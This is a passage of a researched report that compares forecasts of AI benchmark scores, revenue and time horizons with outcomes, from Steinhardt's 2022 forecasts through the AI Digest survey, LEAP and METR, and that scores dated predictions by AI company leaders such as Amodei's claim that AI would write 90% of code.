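In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), Steinhardt published his own forecasts and his reasoning, which came from an hour's exercise with his research group. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month, a pace that would have taken them to 85.1% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an initial jump, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. He also got 71% by adding up the gains from technical improvements he considered likely, such as more training data and better ways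 of choosing among a model's answers.

He then allowed for a year in which little happened. Six record-setting language models had appeared since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If they appear at random at that rate, there is an 18% chance of a year without one. After also considering research aimed specifically at mathematics, he put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at 12%. His median was still 71%, but he raised it to 73% when he saw that the Metaculus median was 74%.

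By 30 June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The table compares these scores with the forecasts and with two baselines. One baseline assumes no change since June 2022, and the other uses Steinhardt's estimates of the past trend, 2.9 points a month for MATH and 1.2 for MMLU.

| Forecast | MATH median | Where 69.6% fell | MMLU median | Where 86.4% fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
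| Metaculus | 74% | About the 38th percentile (estimate) | Close to 82% | Probably above the median |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 41st percentile | 82% | 66th percentile |
| Hypermind (medians from July 2022) | 64.1% | Within the range | 72.5% | Far outside the range |
| Trend continues | 85.1% | 15.5 points below | 81.9% | 4.5 points above |
| No change | 50.3% | 19.3 points above | 67.5% | 18.9 points above |

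The Metaculus percentile is an estimate from the crowd's median and its 75th percentile, 83%, and assumes that the range was symmetrical.

Steinhardt's judgement helped a lot on MATH, where he correctly expected a slowdown. On MMLU, his median was no closer to the result than a straight trend line. Hypermind's MMLU median was almost 14 points too low, and Steinhardt had said in advance that it was too low. Google's Minerva was better at science and mathematics than DeepMind's Chinchilla, which held the MMLU record. He calculated that a system combining their strengths would score 74.2%, which was above Hypermind's median for a year later. On MATH, he thinks Hypermind did better than he or Metaculus, because its range was narrower and still contained the result.

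#### The tournament's forecasts

The tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not about 2023, so the June 2023 results could not resolve its forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt instead judged them against Metaculus's August 2023 forecast for 2024. For each group, he checked what chance Metaculus gave to a score above the group's 95th percentile.

| Forecast for 2024 | Chance that MATH would exceed its 95th percentile | Chance that MMLU would |
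|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 7% | No forecast compared |
| Tournament's AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 25% | 50% |

Steinhardt's median for MATH was 80.7%, close to the experts' 80%. He did better on this test because his 95th percentile was 97.5%, while theirs was 95%. He attributes the difference to practice, since most new forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

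### Steinhardt's ranking and his explanation

He ranked the Metaculus crowd first, slightly ahead of himself, followed by the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, then the Hypermind forecasters.

This reversed his impression from the year before, when he had thought that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. He offers two reasons. Experts who choose to register forecasts may be more accurate than those who don't. The forecasts he had in mind in 2022 also came from casual hallway conversations, while the later ones were numerical predictions with some money at stake, so experts probably put more effort into them. He concluded that experts could forecast benchmarks well with a little training and the right incentives.

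Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH happened, and several were about as large as he had predicted. But he had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more data, and that a new system could be worse than Minerva in some respects. The record-setting system had received much less additional training on mathematics than Minerva had.

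### How comparable were the forecasts?

The forecasters answered at different times, but the later ones did worse, so timing alone can't explain the ranking. Steinhardt and Metaculus forecast in mid-July 2022. Hypermind's questions stayed open until 14 August, which gave its forecasters another month of news and time to read Steinhardt's criticism of their MMLU median. The tournament's participants submitted their final forecasts around October, and at least one cited the first-round results as a warning not to underestimate progress. But they also had to forecast further ahead, which is usually harder.

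A person who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament suggested that Hypermind's crowd forecast might have included outdated predictions. The same person suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had led poorly informed forecasters to guess too low. Either problem would make the crowd look less skilled than its active members were.

Differences in what people knew probably explain part of the early gap between the tournament's superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just reached. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to anticipate Minerva, while the experts may have heard about it before their forecasts were due. But everyone could have known about Minerva by October, and the superforecasters still did worse on his test. The experts also did better on the MATH and MMLU outcomes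 that the Forecasting Research Institute later graded.

A few people knew even more, including the participant who commented on Hypermind. That participant had learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did, and declined to forecast that benchmark in either contest. If others with early access did forecast, their group would have looked more skilled than it was, but there is no evidence that this happened.

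The top of the ranking is the least certain part. Steinhardt moved his MATH forecast towards the crowd's, so the two were not independent, and the change took his median further from the eventual result. He also graded the tournament's forecasts against a later Metaculus forecast, which is weak evidence that Metaculus beat the tournament's experts. He did not calculate a proper score for everyone. He was judging a contest he had also entered, and for MATH he had the final say on ambiguous results, an arrangement he called "perhaps a bit sketchy".

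The rules about which systems counted also lowered the MATH result. The researchers who reported the 69.6% score got about 10 points more with a better way of choosing among the model's answers, but the higher score didn't count because they had used training data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, it would have been near Steinhardt's 68th percentile and about 15 points above Hypermind's median, and Hypermind would have missed badly on both benchmarks.

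There is fairly good evidence that Hypermind did worse than Metaculus on MMLU, and that the tournament's experts did better than its superforecasters on both benchmarks. The evidence is too weak to rank Metaculus against Steinhardt, or to show that either did much better than the tournament's experts.

### Why progress surprised people

Cotra argues that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised nearly everyone, including researchers and superforecasters. She mostly documents the surprise, but she also suggests a cause. She expected companies to spend far more on training than forecasters predicted, and thought this would bring another jump in ability like the recent one. People also had reason to expect slow progress because the benchmarks were designed to be difficult and the MATH paper reported that making models larger barely improved their scores.

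She thinks researchers had become better at forecasting benchmarks by the second round, but not at predicting what AI could do in practice. Her example is the 2022 AI Impacts survey, whose respondents failed to anticipate ChatGPT. But those respondents were different people from the experts who did well on the benchmarks, so the contrast may partly reflect who chose to make numerical forecasts.

In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, Lifland, one of the forecasters, explains that he underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 drew attention to language models. He also paid too little attention to how quickly models had mastered earlier language benchmarks such as SuperGLUE, where they passed human performance in about a year and a half. This complicates the idea that forecasters underestimated AI because they relied too heavily on base rates, since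 the base rate for new language benchmarks would have raised their forecasts.

After the first round, Lifland moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years too late.

He also warned against drawing strong conclusions about AI timelines from "these few data points", and noted that the 2021 study of Metaculus had found weak signs of the opposite error. Steinhardt gave a similar caveat about his own success, which rested on two questions. The questions were closely related, because GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a further-trained version of it set the MATH record. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months later, both scores would probably have been lower in June 2023, and the ranking might have been different.

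## Forecasts made for 2025 and 2026

AI scores on MATH and MMLU had risen much faster than most people expected, so by late 2024 forecasters had good reason to predict faster progress. Two newer projects show whether they did. The website AI Digest asked several hundred people what would happen in AI by the end of 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its expert panel, LEAP, since mid-2025.

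### Who answered the AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran its survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The organisers recruited people through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks.

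The research organisation Epoch AI analysed the results with the two groups that ran the survey. About 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The survey's definition of HLMI covered only cognitive tasks, so it is less demanding than AI Impacts' definition, which includes physical work. Even so, these respondents expected much faster progress than most of the published researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

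Eli Lifland, who had underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark in the earlier contest, helped run this survey. According to his *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he decided how to resolve and score the questions, so he kept his own entry anonymous on the leaderboard.

### Medians and results

The survey asked for the best score on five benchmarks:

- **RE-Bench** sets seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a system can score above 1.
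- **SWE-bench Verified** asks AI to fix 500 real problems in Python software.
- **Cybench** consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- **OSWorld** tests everyday computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- **FrontierMath** contains several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems.

The survey also asked about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and about the share of Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem. The fifth column of the table gives the rise implied by the median forecast as a percentage of the actual rise, so a figure below 100% means the forecast rise was too small.

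| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | Predicted rise ÷ actual rise | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% | 76.5% |
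| Combined annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% | 57.7% |
| Public concern | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | Roughly 700% | 73.0% |

Epoch AI concluded that the benchmark medians were mostly right, with Cybench the one exception. But it first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and corrected it to 72.6% after publishing. With the corrected figure, the OSWorld median was almost 13 points too low, a larger error than on SWE-bench Verified, where the median was seven points too high. The respondents' forecasts were therefore close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

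Part of the Cybench error came from the survey itself, which gave 35% as the best score so far. The organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. Epoch AI also suspects, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers, that many did not extend the existing trend and that they overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish a high score on a test of hacking ability.

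On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from a score that the rules excluded. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for its o3 model, but Binksmith and colleagues say this was the best of five attempts at each problem, while the question allowed only one. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%. Respondents also expected companies to train specifically for this benchmark, and many assumed that scores would climb to about 90% before levelling off. Across all the models Epoch AI had tested, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. To reach the median forecast of 88%, a single system would have had to solve about as many problems as all of those models combined.

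Two of the results are less certain than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Nobody tested newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents had forecast the score on an earlier version of the test.

### What o3 did to the forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so some respondents made their forecasts before the announcement and others after it. The model's reported score on FrontierMath was about 24%, compared with a previous best of 2%.

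The early group's median for the end of 2025 was below 24%, so the score announced for o3 exceeded their one-year forecast within weeks. Epoch AI puts the early median about 30 points below the eventual result and the later median about 10 points above it, which implies medians of roughly 10% and 50%. The survey's overall median of 40% was within one point of the result only because it combined these two groups. Lifland's leaderboard lists 138 people who forecast before the o3 announcement and 275 who forecast after it. If the proportions had been reversed, the overall median would probably have been far too low.

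On FrontierMath, even people who expected unusually fast progress greatly underestimated it before o3, much as forecasters had with MATH in 2021. After o3, with less than a year to go, they overestimated it somewhat. Epoch AI's analyst made the same mistake, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50%, and says he updated too much on o3. The starting score of 24% was also probably inflated. It came from OpenAI's test of o3, while Epoch AI, whose tests produced the final result, measured at most about 19% for the same model.

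### OpenAI's risk levels

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would too. Both ratings rose to medium early in 2025.

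Respondents gave a median 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and the organisers eventually resolved this question as "yes" too. A model would be rated high if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training in a relevant field create such a threat, or help an expert develop a new kind of threat. Many respondents concentrated on the second criterion and argued that it would be difficult to meet. The median forecast on the persuasion question was 40%, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so nobody could resolve the question.

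The average Brier score on the three resolved questions was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each. But that score depends on how the organisers resolved the biological and chemical question, and without that question the average would be 0.14. OpenAI had changed that category as well, and in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the question as ambiguous. All three questions also depended on a company's judgement of its own products, and some respondents thought OpenAI had a reason to report low ratings.

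### Revenue and public concern

Respondents underestimated revenue the most. The median respondent expected the three companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion.

The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI's revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

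Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which would be much lower for a fast-growing company. Of the 33 written explanations Epoch AI checked, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year and 22 were too vague to tell. The confusion wouldn't affect forecasts made by multiplying the starting figure by an expected growth rate.

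Respondents could have forecast more accurately by extrapolating the revenue figures they were shown in the survey. OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. At those growth rates, their combined annualised revenue would have reached roughly $25 billion by the end of 2025. But this result depends heavily on the dates chosen. OpenAI's revenue had grown only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, and extending that two-month trend would have given less than $6 billion for the company.

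Respondents made the opposite error on public concern, which they overestimated. The polling company Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, and slightly under 0.5% had been naming computers or technology. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was 0.625%. Some of those with the highest forecasts expected job losses or worries about AI safety to attract much more attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a small round number.

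### How wide the ranges were

Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range that should contain the result about 80% of the time if they are well calibrated. For each question, 111 to 149 people gave a valid range, well under half of those who answered it.

An average of 77% of the ranges across the seven questions contained the result, which is close to the target and looks much better than the Metaculus crowd's record in the 2021 study. But that average combines ranges that were slightly too wide for SWE-bench Verified (87.0% contained the result) with ranges that were too narrow for revenue (57.7%).

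These percentages alone can't show whether respondents are well calibrated. All 111 revenue ranges were forecasts of the same figure, so one unexpectedly good year for AI companies made many of them wrong together. Seven results are too few to separate overconfidence from bad luck, though over 40% of these respondents had considered revenue of $30 billion very unlikely.

### Cotra's score for her own entry

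Ajeya Cotra, who had argued in 2023 that progress in language models surprised nearly everyone, came third in the survey. In January 2026 she reviewed the forecasts she registered on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also expected too much public concern, but she thought her forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels were fine.

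Her revenue forecast was about $17 billion, nearly the same as the median. She first thought she had misread the question, because the companies' total revenue for 2025 was very close to $17 billion. Then she realised she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so a misreading couldn't explain the error. She now suspects the starting figure was too low.

Cotra points out that she overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated AI's practical usefulness, the opposite of the errors people are commonly thought to make. Lifland reports that three of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and that each did worst, relative to other respondents, on a benchmark where they had predicted too much progress. These three agreed to have their names published, so they may not be typical of the organisation, but their results show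 that forecasters could do well in this survey while overestimating benchmark progress.

Cotra forecasts that the three companies' annualised revenue will be $110 billion in December 2026, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She calls this roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the December 2025 figure, which implies slower growth. AI Digest's new survey for 2026 closed on 25 January and again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion.

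### LEAP's first results

LEAP's recruited experts represent a wider range of opinion than the AI Digest respondents, who chose to take part. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks the panel's superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public the same questions, so the three groups can be compared directly. It reweights the public's answers to match the US population.

In a survey wave that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more, and that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

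The test's problems change over time, so 33% on one set may represent a different level of ability from 33% on the next. As a commenter on the institute's post pointed out, the set also had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the question was asked, the best models had solved one each and three between them. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. Solving five of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%, so the forecast was probably too low, but the result doesn't show by how much.

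Another LEAP question, from a wave published in February, was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). An analysis by the institute in July suggested that AI systems had reached parity with them, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The question requires AI to beat superforecasters, not just match them, so it may remain open for a while.

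No overall score for the panel seems to be available. The institute has said it looks forward to finding out which panelists were most accurate on questions like the one about LiveCodeBench Pro. Other LEAP questions with 2026 forecasts are less closely related to benchmarks, such as the share of new hires at large technology companies who have a year of experience or less.

### Forecasts of the task time horizon

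METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that it completes 80% of the time. Its 50% time horizon is longer because it requires success only half the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that LEAP collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours at the start of that period. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

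On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the time horizon had passed the public's median forecast and covered 84% of the rise that the median expert had expected by the end of the year. It was still 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters', but almost eight months remained, and an improvement of about 10% would pass the experts' median.

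The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies that the time horizon would double about every seven months. This is close to the long-run trend, which Cotra describes as slightly less than two doublings a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, she started from the same trend to predict the longest at the end of the year. Continuing the trend would give slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 because recent progress might have been faster.

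By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought this was much too low. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) she guessed that the true figure for the best models would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The Opus 4.6 estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long they would take a person. She also doubted that METR could create enough long tasks to measure the best models through the end of 2026, so her new forecast may never resolve clearly, even if it is correct.

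The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier after adding new METR results. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that over three months Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's researchers, moved his median date for AI that could replace all of a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

LEAP also asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. If the time horizon reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. So both experts and superforecasters were predicting a slowdown after 2026, with experts predicting a much sharper one. Superforecasters had been more cautious about AI than experts in the 2022 tournament, but on this question they expected faster progress.

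### Where forecasts were still too slow

Forecasters in the 2021 contest anticipated only about 13% of the rise in the best MATH score by June 2022. In the AI Digest survey, the lowest share anticipated for any benchmark was 57%, on Cybench. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that forecasters in general had learned from their mistakes, because the AI Digest respondents were different people with unusually high expectations of AI. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, but few in either group resembled the typical researcher in AI Impacts' surveys.

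The LEAP experts are a better comparison with the earlier groups. They still underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, even though they had seen the surprising results of 2022 and 2023 before they answered.

The size of the error in these forecasts seems to depend more on the starting score than on the subject. Forecasts were far too low for MATH (where the best score was 7%), FrontierMath (2%) and LiveCodeBench Pro, where the best models had solved one problem in 15. They were moderately too low for OSWorld and Cybench, which started at about 25% and 35%, and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55%. When AI can do hardly any of a test, its past scores are a poor guide to how quickly it will improve. Once scores are high, forecasters can see the trend but may underestimate how much the last problems will slow it down. Six benchmarks are too few to establish this pattern,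 and a low starting score also leaves more room for a large surprise.

The revenue error is different because forecasters had several past figures showing very fast growth. People who expected human-level AI within about five years still predicted only about half the revenue that the companies building it earned. They also predicted more than three times the actual level of public concern.

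## Lab leaders and former lab staff: dated predictions checked

Checking how accurate the heads of AI companies have been requires collecting their remarks from interviews, talks and posts. Some former employees have published longer forecasts that include numbers and are easier to check.

### Why remarks are hard to score

Nobody has a representative sample of what company leaders predict, because journalists quote the most striking remarks and critics remember the misses. The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, found that most of the predictions she checked about 2025 had overestimated progress. But she warned that people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely to make notable short-range predictions. A leader who expects AGI in 2035, for example, may have said little that anyone can check yet.

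The predicted dates also vary between statements. On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive in two, three or maybe four years (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025 transcript). That same month, Anthropic told the US government to expect such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Someone checking the prediction could therefore use a deadline of early 2027 or March 2029.

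Amodei said he was 70 or 80% confident in the Nobel-level prediction, but most remarks don't include a probability. Even a forecast with a probability can't be scored if nobody can establish the outcome. In an August 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that AI might enable large-scale bioterrorism within two or three years, and that the chance "could be 50-50". Nobody can safely test whether AI could enable such an attack, and a 50% forecast would get the same Brier score either way.

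Other predictions are partly about the speaker's own company's decisions. Amodei told the same March 2025 audience that Anthropic's models might reach AI Safety Level 3 that year. Anthropic defines this category, which covers models that could, for example, help an unskilled person make a biological weapon, and decides when a model belongs in it. The company did move to level 3, as Amodei had said it might.

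### Eleven predictions that have come due

The table includes a prediction only if a named person or team made it, their own words or figures are on record, the deadline has passed, and there is public evidence about the outcome. Amodei's words come from transcripts, including the Lex Fridman Podcast's November 2024 *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Quotations from Elon Musk, Julian Schrittwieser, Miles Brundage, Gary Marcus and Jessica Taylor come from jessicata's list, which leaves out the surrounding conversation. The revenue forecast comes from AI 2027, a scenario that former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025.

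These conditions exclude some well-known predictions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI able to invent major scientific theories was probably three to five years away, a prediction that can't be judged wrong before 2028. Mark Zuckerberg predicted that AI would soon write most of the code for Meta's own coding agents, but outsiders can't check this without Meta's internal figures. Amodei also told the March 2025 audience that in 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted models that would earn billions of dollars and help people code within five years. The table leaves this out because it relies on his later account.

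| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | In an hour's conversation, a model "could" seem like a generally well-educated person within two or three years | August 2026 | His interviewer judged this basically accurate in early 2026 | Roughly right, but nobody had agreed a test |
| Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | AI beat people at some tasks and failed at others | Too fast |
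| Amodei, November 2024 | The best SWE-bench score will "probably" rise from 50% to 90% in a year | November 2025 | 80.9% by the end of 2025 | Too fast |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | About half of merged code at Anthropic in October 2025 | Too fast |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic's models "may" reach its Safety Level 3 | End of 2025 | Anthropic moved to level 3 | Right, but Anthropic sets the level |
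| AI 2027, April 2025 | The leading AI company's annualised revenue will reach $18 billion | End of 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI | Slightly too slow |
| Brundage (formerly OpenAI), 2025 | AI will become able to cause a very serious incident this year | End of 2025 | No strong sign of it, according to jessicata | Probably too fast |
| Schrittwieser (Anthropic), 2025 | Models will be able to work alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | METR's 50% time horizon was about 12 hours in February 2026, and its 80% time horizon about 3 hours in May | Right at 50% success, but not at 80% as of May |
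| Altman (OpenAI), October 2025 | OpenAI will have an intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | OpenAI said it had met the goal | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Marcus (AI critic), 2025 | No single system will solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage | End of 2025 | None did, according to jessicata | Right |
| Taylor (outside researcher), 2023 | AI will still fail a certain word puzzle, or a similar one that people find easy | 2025 | She graded herself wrong | Too slow |

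Marcus and Taylor are outsiders who expected slower progress, and one of them was right. Of the other nine predictions, four were too fast, one was slightly too slow, and four were right only with qualifications. Two of those four depended on a company's assessment of its own work, one had no agreed test, and Schrittwieser's holds only if a model may fail half the time. His prediction was also about how long a model can work unsupervised, which METR's time horizon doesn't measure.

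The proportions don't estimate how often insiders are right, because nobody knows how many of their other predictions went unquoted. The SWE-bench prediction can be compared directly with outsiders' forecasts. Amodei predicted 90%, and the median respondent to the AI Digest survey, which opened a few weeks later, predicted 88%. Both were too high. Amodei added that it "might even be less than that", probably meaning less than a year, which would make his forecast slightly worse. His job gave him no visible advantage on this question, though his company was building some of the highest-scoring models.

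### "90 percent of the code"

In March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how it should fit together with other code. He was answering a question about jobs, and did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

If he meant all code everywhere, he was badly wrong. In autumn 2025 The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the estimate would have to be very wrong for the prediction to have been right.

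*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the more charitable view that Amodei meant his own company. Redwood drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff, and estimated that AI wrote about half of the company's merged code (code added to a codebase that other employees use or that the company might deploy). Some teams had reached 90%, but most hadn't.

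Seven months later, in May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Individual engineers had already reported higher figures. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said AI had written all of his code for over two months.

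| What counts as "the code" | Share written by AI | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | About 40% | Autumn 2025 | The Information, quoting Claude's estimate |
| Production code, everywhere | 20–25% | Autumn 2025 | The Information, quoting Claude's estimate |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | October 2025 | Redwood Research |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that staff run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | October 2025 | Redwood Research |
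| One senior engineer's code | 100% | January 2026 | Nolan |
| Merged code at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic |

Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. It considers the 80% figure conservative because it can't trace the origin of every line, and some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude came from other automatic tools, not people. If Claude wrote 82% of the lines, automatic tools 9% and people 9%, for example, Claude would have written 90% of the lines that came from either Claude or a person. The prediction could therefore have been true of Anthropic by May 2026, but that was eight months after the latest date Amodei gave.

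Redwood Research treats his words as a 65% chance of success within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42 and a log score of −1.05, both worse than the 0.25 and −0.69 he would have got by saying 50%. The second half of his prediction, about AI writing essentially all the code within a year, can't be scored this way because he said only that it "may" happen, which commits him to almost nothing.

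#### How Amodei retold it

Six months after making the prediction, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research found that news articles repeated the "absolutely true" claim without this correction.

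In early 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he now described the prediction as being about 90% of the *lines* of code, and said it had come true at Anthropic and for many of its customers. He complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. The 2025 transcript supports him on that point, but it doesn't support the claim that the 90% prediction "happened at Anthropic" on time, at least for merged code.

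In the same interview, Amodei called the share of lines a very weak criterion. Redwood Research agrees, and guesses that even at 90% engineers would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value. But in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also partly controls the share of lines, since it can encourage its engineers to use Claude for everything.

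### Musk's date for AI smarter than any human

In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. jessicata graded this prediction "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate.

Musk's prediction was clearly wrong if "smarter" includes being able to carry out a long project, which people usually expect of a smart person. In January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon that METR had measured was under five hours, while many people can work on one problem for months. The prediction could be defended if "smarter" meant knowing about more subjects, since a leading model can answer questions on more subjects than any person can.

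The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 if "probably" meant 60%, and 0.81 if it meant 90%. Most remarks in the table have the same problem because they don't state a probability. Aidan McLau, one of the few people on jessicata's list who did, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics) in 2025. None did, so his score is 0.36.

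Musk made a similar prediction in 2025, saying that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if it didn't, would arrive "next year for sure". He defined it as smarter than any human at anything, which seems more demanding than his 2024 wording. As the first deadline approached, he became more confident but moved the date back by up to a year, to the end of 2026.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

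In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the company the goals of building an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028, according to Harvey's *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal, "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

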